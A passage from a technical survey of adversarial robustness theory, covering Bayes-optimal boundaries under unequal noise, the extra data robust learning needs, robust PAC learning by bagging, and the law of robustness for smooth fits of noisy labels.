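Nobody knows the ideal boundary for real photographs, so the studies above could not test it directly. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, instead generated realistic images from distributions they knew exactly. They fitted a mixture of many normal distributions to each class of face photographs and handwritten digits. Each normal distribution varies mainly along 10 directions for faces or 6 for digits, with a little noise in every other direction. They drew new images from these mixtures. A formula gives the density of any image under each class, so they could compute the Bayes classifier, which was close to 100% accurate.

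They made 3 datasets of digits and 12 of faces, for tasks such as recognizing smiles. The images are somewhat blurred but close to real ones. Networks trained on the artificial faces and tested on real photographs were only about 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real photographs.

Richardson and Weiss prove that whether the ideal boundary is safe depends on whether the two classes have similar noise. If all the normal distributions spread equally far along their sheets and have the same, very small noise, the distance from almost every image to the ideal boundary is at least half the smallest distance between sheets of different classes. If instead one class has almost no variation in some direction in which the other varies, almost every image of the first class lies very close to the ideal boundary. Neither result depends on d.

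The case of equal means shows why unequal noise can make the Bayes classifier vulnerable to attack. If the standard deviation is 0.01 in class 1 and 1 in class 0, the classifier predicts class 1 only between −0.03 and 0.03. It errs on 1.3% of inputs, but an attacker who can shift each input by up to r = 0.04 can push every class 1 input out of that interval.

The experimental results matched the theorems. Richardson and Weiss made a symmetric version of each dataset, with equal noise throughout, and an asymmetric version, in which each class also had one component with much larger noise. They measured the average Euclidean change that an attacker needed to alter a correct prediction. For the Bayes classifier that separates male from female faces, the average change was 3.3 on the symmetric version and 0.9 on the asymmetric one. Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes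 of around 3 visibly altered the face.

They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where they knew that a safe and accurate boundary existed. Besides convolutional networks, they used support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a boundary with a wide margin on either side. A linear SVM has a flat boundary. A radial basis function (RBF) SVM compares inputs with training examples by their distance, so its boundary can curve. The average change needed was:

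| Task | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On all 15 tasks, the networks were 98% to 100% accurate but easier to attack than the Bayes classifier. Making them wider or deeper did not help, and neither did training on up to a million images. TRADES, a training method that penalises predictions that change within the attack radius, produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was much less accurate.

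Some of the RBF SVMs also traded accuracy for robustness, typically scoring 92% to 96% on the face tasks and only 86% for brown hair. The clearest evidence comes from the tasks where the SVMs made no errors on the test images: eyeglasses, male and female faces, and the three pairs of digits. For eyeglasses, the RBF SVM and the network both reached 100% accuracy, but fooling the SVM required a change more than twice as large. A standard method could therefore learn a robust boundary from the same training images, and the networks' weakness came from how they learned.

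Richardson and Weiss found the same order of robustness among the three kinds of classifier on real photographs. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the RBF SVMs were on average 7% less accurate than the networks. With real images, the experiment cannot distinguish bad learning from a fragile ideal boundary, because real classes may have unequal noise.

### Where the ideal boundary is undefined

All the adversarial examples in these experiments lay off the sheets, where images almost never occur. The Bayes classifier still made a definite prediction for them because normal noise gives every possible image some probability density. When the noise is equal and very small, the ideal rule assigns such an image to the nearest sheet, which is a safe way to extend the rule. When the noise is unequal, the ideal rule assigns nearly everything off the sheets to the class with more noise, so the boundary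 runs close to the other class. The safety of the ideal boundary therefore depends on densities too small to detect in any realistic sample.

The distribution of real photographs may have zero density at an attacker's image. If so, many different rules are Bayes classifiers, and some of them, like the earlier rule that used the sign of x₁ + 100x₂, are far easier to attack than others.

Robust error breaks some of these ties because it also depends on predictions at points an attacker can reach from natural inputs. Predictions at points more than r from every natural input affect neither kind of error, so even an adversarial Bayes classifier may label those points arbitrarily.

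## Does a robust boundary take more data to learn?

The 2016 argument is that a defender needs more data because they need a richer class. Robustness might also require more data even when the class stays the same. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where this happens. One example is enough to learn an accurate boundary, but learning a robust one takes many.

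### An accurate boundary from one example

In the Gaussian model, two equally common classes follow normal distributions around opposite centres, θ for class 1 and −θ for class 0. Each of the d measurements has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which is a constant times d^(1/4). The length of θ is about √d, so a typical measurement has a mean of about +1 or −1. When d is large, each measurement is only a weak clue to the class, but together they determine it almost perfectly.

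The learner has to estimate θ. A simple way is to reverse the sign of every training input from class 0 and average all the inputs. The learned rule uses this average, w, as its weights and predicts class 1 when w·x is positive. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, if the constant in σ is small enough, a single training example gives an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability.

For example, let d = 3,072 and σ = 4.5, draw the coordinates of θ from a standard normal distribution, and let the attacker change every measurement by up to r = 0.5. A rule that used the true θ would almost never be wrong, even under this attack. The averaging rule has roughly these errors:

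| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 99% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 46% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 1.5% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 0.01% |

With one training example, w equals θ plus noise 4.5 times as large as θ. On natural inputs the effects of this noise mostly cancel out, but an attacker who knows w can make them add up. More training examples reduce the noise and leave the attacker less to exploit.

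### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

Schmidt and colleagues prove that every method, not just averaging, needs many examples when d is large. Their proof treats θ as random, with standard normal coordinates. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average w multiplied by n/(n + σ²), which shrinks every coordinate towards zero. If n is much smaller than σ², all the coordinates of this estimate are likely to be smaller than r.

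The attacker can then subtract the whole estimate from every class 1 input and add it to every class 0 input. Given only the training data, a new class 1 input follows a normal distribution centered on the estimate, and a new class 0 input follows one with the same spread centered on the negative of the estimate. The attack centers both distributions at zero, so they become identical. Any classifier learned from the training data is then wrong half the time, averaged over the possible values of θ.

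Each coordinate of the estimate has a typical size of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times as large. The attack therefore succeeds as long as n is at most of order r²σ²/log d. Since σ² grows like √d, this is of order

r²√d / log d.

Averaging needs at most on the order of r²√d examples for r up to 1/4, so the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor and constants. For r below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.

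Those constants matter at realistic sizes. With a million measurements, σ = 19.1 and r = 0.5, the proof shows that every method fails with three examples, while averaging needs about 90. With 3,072 measurements and σ = 4.5, the proof does not rule out success even with one example. The theorem is more informative about how the number of examples required grows. For large d, a hundred times as many measurements require about ten times as many examples, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

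A richer class of classifiers does not help in this model, because a flat boundary is already the most robust kind and the lower bound on the number of examples holds for every class and any amount of computing time. In the 2016 theorems, which assumed ample data, adversarial examples resulted from the limits of the class. Here the class contains a robust rule, but the learner cannot identify it from a few examples.

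### A nonlinear step that removes the cost

Schmidt and colleagues' second task, the Bernoulli model, needs as little data for ordinary learning as the first but behaves differently under attack. Every measurement is +1 or −1, much as most pixels in MNIST images are nearly white or nearly black. Class 1 has a pattern θ of +1s and −1s, class 0 has the opposite pattern, and each measurement matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example again gives an ordinary error of at most 1%.

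With d = 3,072 and τ = 0.11, each measurement matches its class's pattern 61% of the time. A linear rule that uses a single training example as its weights misclassifies about 0.3% of inputs, but about 99.8% if an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.1. Learning θ exactly would help, but a linear rule with weights θ is still wrong half the time at r = 0.22. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a small robust error at r above 3τ. Below that radius, any method that returns a linear classifier needs at least on the order of r²d/log d examples. When r is close to τ, this is about √d/log d, as in the Gaussian model.

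The remedy is to round each measurement to +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative before classifying the input. An attacker with r below 1 can change the size of a measurement but not its sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. The rule learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% at every radius below 1.

Rounding leaves every natural input unchanged, so the new class can label natural inputs only in the ways that the linear class could, and its VC dimension is no larger. Although rounding makes the boundary nonlinear, it therefore doesn't support the 2016 advice to use a richer class. The learner needs less data because the new class already treats the inputs between natural ones safely, which no longer has to be learned from examples.

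### How much data images take

Schmidt and colleagues first tested whether real images behave this way by applying adversarial training to two datasets. On MNIST, a network's robust accuracy was around 90% on test images and not much higher on training images. On CIFAR-10, a network fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reports the same 47% for this kind of training, with robust accuracy of about 96% on the training images.

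Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack radius, they recorded the best test accuracy over several model sizes and training radii. The networks always needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show where accuracy levels off. Ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

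They also tested the prediction about rounding. In an MNIST network, they replaced the first layer with a fixed one that pushes pixel values towards black or white. This greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. At r = 0.1, the change alone made the network nearly as robust as the best networks of the time. The original network could have learned such a layer, so using a fixed one reduced what the network could represent. On CIFAR-10, whose colours take many intermediate values, a similar layer made no significant difference.

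The evidence for images is weaker than the theorem, which covers every algorithm but only in the Gaussian model. The image results show only that adversarial training, as practised in 2018, needed more data. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have less noise than their model, and that the bound could fail to apply to a method with good prior knowledge of θ. The network with 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Frank cites shows that 47% was not the limit. Extra unlabelled or generated images might also supply some of the missing data.

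Yin and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to how training restricts the weights. The damage that a maximum-norm attack does to a linear score grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and if training limits only the Euclidean length of w, to W say, this sum can be as large as W√d. Their bound on the gap between training and test performance then includes an extra term of order

rW√(d/n).

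Limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values removes the factor √d. In experiments with 1,000 MNIST images, penalising this sum reduced the gap. But the extra term concerns the largest gap over all classifiers in the class, and a learner may be able to avoid the classifiers with the largest gaps.

### When the best fit in the class fails

Schmidt and colleagues left open how much data robust learning takes when the hypothesis class is fixed and the distribution can be anything, as in PAC learning. According to Yin and colleagues, Cullina and colleagues soon found that an attack does not increase the relevant VC dimension for flat boundaries, but other classes are harder.

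Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, set up the general problem. Each input has a set of allowed changes, such as a ball of radius r, and they assume that some classifier in the class has no robust error. The task is the same as in ordinary PAC learning, except that ε limits the robust error. The obvious method is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks a classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates this in practice.

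Picking the classifier that best fits the training data works for every class with a finite VC dimension when there is no attacker, but it can fail against an attacker even when v = 1. One example uses 30 points so far apart that an attacker cannot move any two of them to the same place. Each classifier in the class predicts 1 everywhere except at ten isolated holes, where it predicts 0. Each of its holes is near a different one of the 30 points, not on the point itself but close enough for the attacker to move the point there. The class has one classifier for every choice of ten points, and no two classifiers share a hole.

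This class has v = 1 because no two points can take all four combinations of labels. Two holes of the same classifier always have the same label, and two holes of different classifiers are never both labeled 0.

Now pick 20 of the 30 points at random and suppose that only these occur as natural inputs, all with label 1. The classifier whose ten holes lie near the other ten points has no robust error. But ten training examples include at most ten of the 20 points, so a learner has to guess the rest. Whichever classifier it picks from the class, on average at least five of the ten holes lie near points that occur, so the average robust error is at least 25%.

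More examples would solve this case, but a learner with m examples fails on the same construction with 3m points. Montasser and colleagues combine versions of every size into a single class, still with v = 1, for which no number of examples is enough.

This failure affects only proper learners, which must return a classifier from the class. An improper learner may return any rule, including a majority vote among classifiers in the class. In the example, a vote among any three different classifiers predicts 1 everywhere, because no two of them share a hole. This vote has no robust error, although it is not in the class.

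Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, v. Their method needs on the order of v·v*/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the term for δ. The dual VC dimension, v*, is the largest number of classifiers in the class whose predictions take every possible combination as the input varies. For flat boundaries v* is of order v, but for some classes it is 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10, the bound could therefore be about 2,000 times the one for ordinary learning.

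### Voting over random halves of the data

Two independent results in 2026 showed that the extra factor is unnecessary. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, both proved that robust learning takes at most of order

(v + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. This is the formula that Hanneke had proved in 2015 for learning without an attacker. No smaller bound can cover every kind of attack, because an attacker who cannot change anything is one of the cases.

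Both methods are forms of bagging, a technique from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and takes a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, "binomial bagging", has three steps:

1. For every subset of the n training examples, including the empty one, find a classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on that subset.
2. At any input, let all 2ⁿ classifiers vote.
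3. Predict the label with more votes.

A random subset contains each example with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the number of examples it contains has a binomial distribution.

The vote helps because an attacker has to find one changed input that fools at least half of the classifiers. Each classifier may have a hole near the same natural input, as in the example with 30 points, but if the holes are in different places, no single change fools many classifiers.

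### Counting the mistakes

Suppose some classifier in the class has no robust errors on the n training examples. For each example, the proof applies binomial bagging to the other n − 1 and checks whether any allowed change to the held-out example makes the vote misclassify it. Let q be the number of examples for which this happens. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60v, however large n is.

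Each failure has at least one changed input at which the vote is wrong, and we choose one as its witness. Exactly half of all 2ⁿ subsets leave out the removed example, and only their classifiers vote in its test. At least half of those classifiers are wrong at the witness, so at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers are wrong there.

The classifiers are therefore wrong at an average of at least q/4 witnesses. Let s be the share of classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more. These are wrong at no more than q witnesses, and the rest are wrong at fewer than q/5, so the average is at most sq + (1 − s)q/5. For this to reach q/4, s must be at least 1/16.

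Next, record which witnesses each classifier gets wrong. The q witnesses are fixed points and all the classifiers come from a class with VC dimension v, so a standard result called Sauer's lemma limits the number of different patterns. When q is larger than v, there are at most (eq/v)^v of them, where e ≈ 2.718. At least 2ⁿ/16 classifiers have patterns with q/5 or more errors, so at least one such pattern must occur for at least

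2ⁿ / (16 (eq/v)^v)

subsets.

But a pattern with many errors can come from only a few subsets. If a subset contains an example, its classifier is right at every allowed change to that example, including the witness. A classifier that is wrong at q/5 particular witnesses must therefore come from a subset that leaves out all of the corresponding examples. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

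2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q, while for a given v the right side grows only like a power of q. At q = 60v, the left side is 4,096^v and the right side is about 16 × 163^v, which is smaller whenever v is at least 1. The gap widens for larger q, so q cannot exceed 60v.

A removed example is as good as a new one for testing, because all examples come from the same distribution. The average robust error of binomial bagging with n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60v/n. If v = 10, about 60,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%.

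This guarantee holds on average over training sets. To get one that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply the method to the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1 and take a vote among the results. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, they use separate data to choose the share of votes needed for a prediction, instead of fixing it at one half. The number of examples needed then grows like v/ε², again as in ordinary learning.

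Some classes do allow a proper learner. Suppose that, for any collection of classifiers in the class, the class also contains one that matches their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them differ from it. Returning that classifier instead of the vote gives a proper learner that needs on the order of (kv log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

### The cost in training runs

Exact binomial bagging is impractical because even 50 examples have more than 10¹⁵ subsets. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote. A small selection is enough for most inputs, but the attacker looks for inputs where the selection poorly approximates the full vote. To be accurate at every input, the learner needs on the order of v* subsets, plus logarithmic terms, so the amount of computation still depends on the dual VC dimension, v*.

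Montasser's own method also needs on the order of v* + log(1/δ) training runs, and he proves that the dependence on v* is unavoidable for some classes. His proof covers learners that can use the class only by running robust empirical risk minimisation. For each v, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any such learner with fewer than v* runs can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. This happens because so few classifiers always fail to distinguish some pair of points that the robust classifier gives opposite labels.

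In ordinary learning, three runs and a majority vote are enough to achieve the best possible rate. With v = 10, robust learning may take at least 2,047 runs. The difference is much smaller for flat boundaries, where v* is of order v. The runs can also be done in parallel.

If the attacker has a limited number of options, a learner can use more data and fewer runs. With k allowed changes per input, a single run needs about log k times as many examples as the vote does, according to bounds that Montasser recounts. For a CIFAR-10 image at r = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so log k is about 8,700.

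Each run may be hard, because it requires finding the worst allowed change to every example. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, therefore built a robust learner out of an ordinary one that ignores attacks. The number of calls to the ordinary learner grows with log k, where k is the number of allowed changes to each example, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable.

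### If the right label can change within the attack radius

All these results use a robust error that keeps an input's label fixed when the attacker changes the input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies a definition that requires the learned rule to agree with the true rule at every point the attacker can reach, even where the true label changes. Under that definition, only trivial classes are robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can change only one bit of the input.

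Learning is difficult here because the attacker can reach points that never occur naturally. Suppose the only natural input is 00, with label 0, and two candidate rules agree on it but disagree on 01. No learner can tell from natural data which rule is true, however much it has, so any learner is wrong at 01 for one of them. If the label is instead fixed at that of the natural input, the learner can avoid this problem by predicting 0 at both points.

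Restricting the distribution does not always help. Gourdeau considers rules that predict 1 only if certain bits are all 1, on inputs whose bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The number of examples needed grows at least like 2^b, where b is the number of bits the attacker can change. If the true rule requires 40 particular bits to be 1, only about one natural input in a trillion has label 1. A learner with a million examples will almost certainly see only the label 0 and learn nothing about which bits matter. Yet about half of natural inputs already have at least 20 of the 40 bits set to 1, so an attacker with b = 20 can turn them into inputs whose true label is 1.

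### Cheap tasks and worst cases

Even with a fixed label, robustness multiplies the data requirement by about √d in the Gaussian model but adds no factor in the 2026 theorems. These results seem to disagree because the theorems give the number of examples that is enough for the hardest distribution, while ordinary learning needs unusually few examples in the Gaussian model.

Flat boundaries in 3,072 dimensions have v = 3,073. For an error of 1%, the formula gives about 307,000 examples, ignoring constants, with or without an attacker. In the Gaussian example, averaging needed one example for an ordinary error below 1% but about 11 for a robust error of 1%. Both numbers are far below the worst-case figure.

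An engineer works with a particular distribution, so the comparison in the Gaussian model is closer to practice. Large networks classify ordinary photographs well with far fewer examples than worst-case formulas require, so robustness could still require many more. The SVHN curves suggest that it does. The 2026 theorems don't rule this out for large networks. A network that can fit every possible labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has v of at least 50,000, so the bound 60v/n is at least 60, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

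The theorems also measure success against the most robust classifier in the class. If every classifier in a class has a robust error of at least 40%, a learner that reaches 41% has nearly succeeded by this measure. A defender who wants a lower error has to use a class that contains a better classifier, and if that class has ten times the VC dimension, the worst-case data requirement also grows tenfold. This is the increase in data described in the 2016 argument, and the theorems show that robustness multiplies the worst-case requirement by at most a constant factor.

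For a given class, robust learning may still require more computation. Adversarial training, the common practice, usually produces a single network from the chosen class, which makes it a proper learner, whereas the proofs of the 2026 guarantees rely on votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images.

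## How many parameters does it take to fit training data smoothly?

A straight line has two parameters and can pass through any two points. More generally, fitting n points with a curve takes about n parameters, according to an old mathematical result that Quanta Magazine recounts. But a curve with so few parameters may have to swing sharply between its training points, which helps an attacker. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved the "law of robustness": if the labels are noisy, fitting them without sharp swings takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. More data therefore calls for a larger model, whereas the 2016 argument was that a richer model needs more data.

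The Lipschitz constant, L, of a function f is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input moves, so that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, in the Euclidean norm. Suppose a classifier predicts one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative, and f equals +1 or −1 at every training example. An attacker then has to move a training example by at least 1/L to change the prediction. If L = 2, every training example is safe up to a radius of 0.5. If L = 28, the guarantee covers only 0.036.

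### The law of robustness

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, restate the conditions of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem. The labels lie between −1 and 1, and their noise level, σ², is the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the labels are +1 or −1 and a random 10% are wrong, the average label at each input is 0.8 or −0.8, and σ² = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Even the best possible prediction has this mean squared error on new examples. A function whose mean squared error on the training examples is only σ² − ε must therefore have fitted some of the noise. The law is that, with high probability, every such function in a class with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

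ε√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. This assumes inputs scaled to a typical length of about 1.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images and d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. For a dataset of this size with noisy labels, the square root takes these values:

| Parameters (p) | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

The labels have to be noisy because clean ones may be easy to fit smoothly. If every label were the first coordinate of its input, a linear function with d parameters and L = 1 would fit any number of examples.

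The theorem requires the input distribution to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average for most inputs. Normal distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere meet this condition, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

Finally, the parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. Otherwise p would be a poor measure of how many functions the class contains, because a single number with unlimited digits can specify any of infinitely many functions, as the parameter w did in the rules based on sin(wx).

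### Why smooth functions cannot follow random labels

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels yᵢ are coin tosses, +1 or −1, independent of the inputs xᵢ. A function f that fits them all has yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1 for each of the n examples, so these products add up to n.

For a single function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data, each f(xᵢ) is the function's average plus a deviation. The averages contribute almost nothing to the sum of yᵢf(xᵢ), because the positive and negative labels nearly cancel. The deviations are only about L/√d and enter with random signs, so their sum is typically about L√(n/d). To reach n, it would have to be √(nd)/L times its typical size. If the deviations are roughly normal, this has probability about e^(−nd/(2L²)).

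A class contains many functions, so one of them might fit the labels by luck. If a thousand values per parameter are enough to approximate every function in the class, there are effectively 1,000^p functions to try, or 10^3,000,000 when p = 1 million. For data of MNIST's size and L = 1.5, each function has a chance of about 10^−4,500,000 of fitting the labels, so almost certainly none does. At L = 2 the chance is about 10^−2,600,000, and this argument no longer rules out a fit. The number of functions offsets the small chance of each one fitting when nd/(2L²) equals p log 1,000, which makes L proportional to √(nd/p).

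The constants in the rigorous proof weaken the bound much more. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, calculates them and gets a lower bound on L of (ε/512)·√(nd/Q) for normally distributed inputs, where Q is at least 3.9p. With a million parameters and data of MNIST's size, this bound is below 0.01. Two typical inputs are about 1.4 apart, and fitting opposite labels on them already requires L to be at least 1.4. For a model with as many parameters as training examples, the proven bound would exceed this trivial one only if the inputs had more than two million dimensions. The law is therefore a guide to how the necessary size grows, but is not suitable for calculating the size of a particular network.

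### Which dimension counts

The factor d comes entirely from concentration, and the number of pixels may greatly overstate it. Suppose we replace each pixel of a digit with four copies at half the brightness. The dimension rises from 784 to 3,136, and nd rises from 47 million to 188 million. But the distance between any two images stays the same, so the new images are exactly as hard to fit smoothly as the old ones. In the theorem, a constant in the concentration condition grows fourfold and cancels the increase in d.

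Real digits also vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the data lie on a suitable lower-dimensional surface, d can be the dimension of that surface. If 20 underlying numbers determined each digit, nd would be 1.2 million, and the bound for a model with a million parameters would be about 1.1 before constants, instead of 6.9. It is not known whether real images concentrate in the required way. In a small experiment with artificial, normally distributed data, von Berg and colleagues weakened concentration by increasing the variance of the inputs, and widening the network then did less to move its boundary away from the data.

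Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a lower bound of order ε√(n/p) without assuming any concentration, for inputs in a bounded region and parameters of reasonable size. This bound no longer has the factor d, and it is rarely much above 1, since fitting the noise takes about n parameters anyway.

They also proved a bound of order εn^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. In a unit square, 60,000 points lie only about 1/245 apart, and the function has to change by 2 over that distance wherever two neighbours have opposite labels. In 784 dimensions the points can be far apart, and 60,000^(1/784) is only 1.01. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses, including the common ones for classification.

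### One neuron per training example

The law began as a conjecture about small networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered functions of the form

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘψ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each of the m terms is a neuron, and ψ is a fixed activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t), which equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. The training inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1, and each label is set by a coin toss. The conjecture was that any such network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant at least on the order of √(n/m), however large its weights. Since each neuron has about d parameters, p is about md, so this bound agrees with √(nd/p).

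Earlier work had shown that about n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels. For a dataset the size of MNIST, that is about 77 neurons, ignoring constants, and the conjecture puts the network's Lipschitz constant at √d or more. Reducing it to a value that doesn't grow with d would take about 60,000 neurons, one per training example.

With that many neurons, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

f(x) = 10y₁·ReLU(x₁·x − 0.9) + … + 10yₙ·ReLU(xₙ·x − 0.9).

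Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so xᵢ·xⱼ is close to 0 for any two different examples. Each neuron is therefore active only in a small cap around its own example, where it outputs exactly the right label. The caps don't overlap, so L is at most 10. If the conjecture is right, no network with far fewer neurons can fit the data as smoothly as this one, which simply memorises each example.

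One neuron can also fit several examples with the same label, but with a steeper slope. Let w be the sum of a group of 100 nearly perpendicular examples. The neuron 2·ReLU(w·x − ½) outputs 1 at every example in the group and 0 at the others, as long as the group is small compared with d. Its slope is twice the length of w, or about 20, while a neuron of this kind for a single example has a slope of 2. Fitting 100 times as many examples therefore makes the neuron ten times as steep, consistent with √(n/m). But several such neurons can be active at the same point, and for the network as a whole Bubeck and colleagues could prove only that L need not exceed order n/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

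They tested the two extremes by training networks and recording the steepest slope at randomly drawn points. As d grew, this slope stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons but grew roughly in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons. They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about as large as d.

### Kinks that cannot cancel

The 2021 theorem settled the conjecture, up to logarithms, for networks whose weights are not too large. It could not cover arbitrary weights because its proof counts parameter settings, and unlimited weights have infinitely many settings that differ appreciably. With three layers the restriction is essential, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing networks with huge weights that break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved in July 2026 that two-layer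 networks need no such restriction if the activation is continuous and made of straight pieces, as ReLU is. For random labels, the bound is of order

√( n / (m log(Cmnd)) ),

where C is a constant, so it falls short of the conjecture by only one logarithmic factor.

The proof counts functions instead of weights. Two neurons with weights of +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 may cancel completely, so a network with enormous weights can compute a function with gentle slopes. Shmalo first rewrites each network to remove such redundancy. A ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of a hyperplane (a flat surface of dimension d − 1) and sloped on the other, so it has a kink along the hyperplane. Neurons with kinks on the same hyperplane merge into one, which disappears if its coefficient is zero.

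The remaining kinks lie on distinct hyperplanes, so they cannot cancel. Two distinct hyperplanes either never meet or meet in a set of dimension d − 2, which is too small to cover either of them. Each hyperplane therefore contains a point that no other kink passes through. Crossing the hyperplane at a right angle there changes the function's slope by exactly the coefficient of that one neuron, because the rest of the function is linear nearby. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope is between −L and L on both sides, so the coefficient is at most 2L in absolute value.

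Two neurons with coefficients +1,000 and −1,000 and kinks at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.001 have a sum of 0 to the left of both kinks and 1 to the right. Between the kinks, the sum rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1,000. The large coefficients therefore produce a large Lipschitz constant, even though the function never exceeds 1.

A smooth two-layer function can therefore be described with bounded numbers, whatever weights the original network had. Shmalo can then count the functions much as Bubeck and Sellke did. On a sphere, the argument needs at least three dimensions. When d = 2, the sphere is a circle, and each line crosses it at only two points. The four lines along the sides of an inscribed quadrilateral meet the circle at the quadrilateral's corners, where kinks of opposite sign can cancel.

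The argument also does not cover activations without kinks. If the two neurons with coefficients of ±1,000 use an S-shaped activation such as 1/(1 + e^(−t)), their sum is nearly the derivative of that activation, and the sum's slope stays below 0.1. The conjecture remains open for such activations except in very narrow networks. Shmalo proved it for a single neuron with any Lipschitz activation, without the logarithm.

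It is also unclear whether narrow ReLU networks can be as smooth as the bound allows. Shmalo constructs a network with 2n neurons that fits the data with L below 5, which matches the bound up to the logarithm. In a small experiment, Shmalo trained networks to fit random labels on 192 examples in 24 dimensions while penalising steepness. Increasing the number of neurons from 24 to 384 reduced the steepest measured slope only from 5.5 to 4.8, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. Training may have failed to find the smoothest fit.

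### Inputs with heavier tails

Some ordinary distributions do not satisfy isoperimetry. It fails, for example, when each coordinate has a density proportional to e^(−|x|), because extreme values are then more common than under a normal distribution. This distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Peter extended the law to log-concave inputs whose variance in every direction is at most of order 1/d. For these inputs, the chance that a smooth function differs from its average by t falls like e^(−t√d/L), instead of e^(−t²d/(2L²)).

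The bound is the same as before if Q, which is p times a logarithmic factor plus a small term, is at most 61n. The bound initially had a further loss of √(log d), about 2.6 for MNIST's dimension, but in 2026 Bizeul and colleagues announced a proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture that removes it.

The condition on Q excludes the largest models. If the logarithmic factor is 10, it allows about six parameters per training example, far fewer than the nd parameters that a smooth fit is supposed to need. For larger models, Peter proves a weaker bound, of order εn√d/p. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls to 1 at n√d parameters. For data of MNIST's size, that is 1.7 million parameters, compared with 47 million for nd. Peter also shows that some log-concave inputs allow such smooth fits, but only when Q is more than 268 million times n. The stronger bound might therefore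 still be true for models of realistic size.

### From smooth scores to decision boundaries

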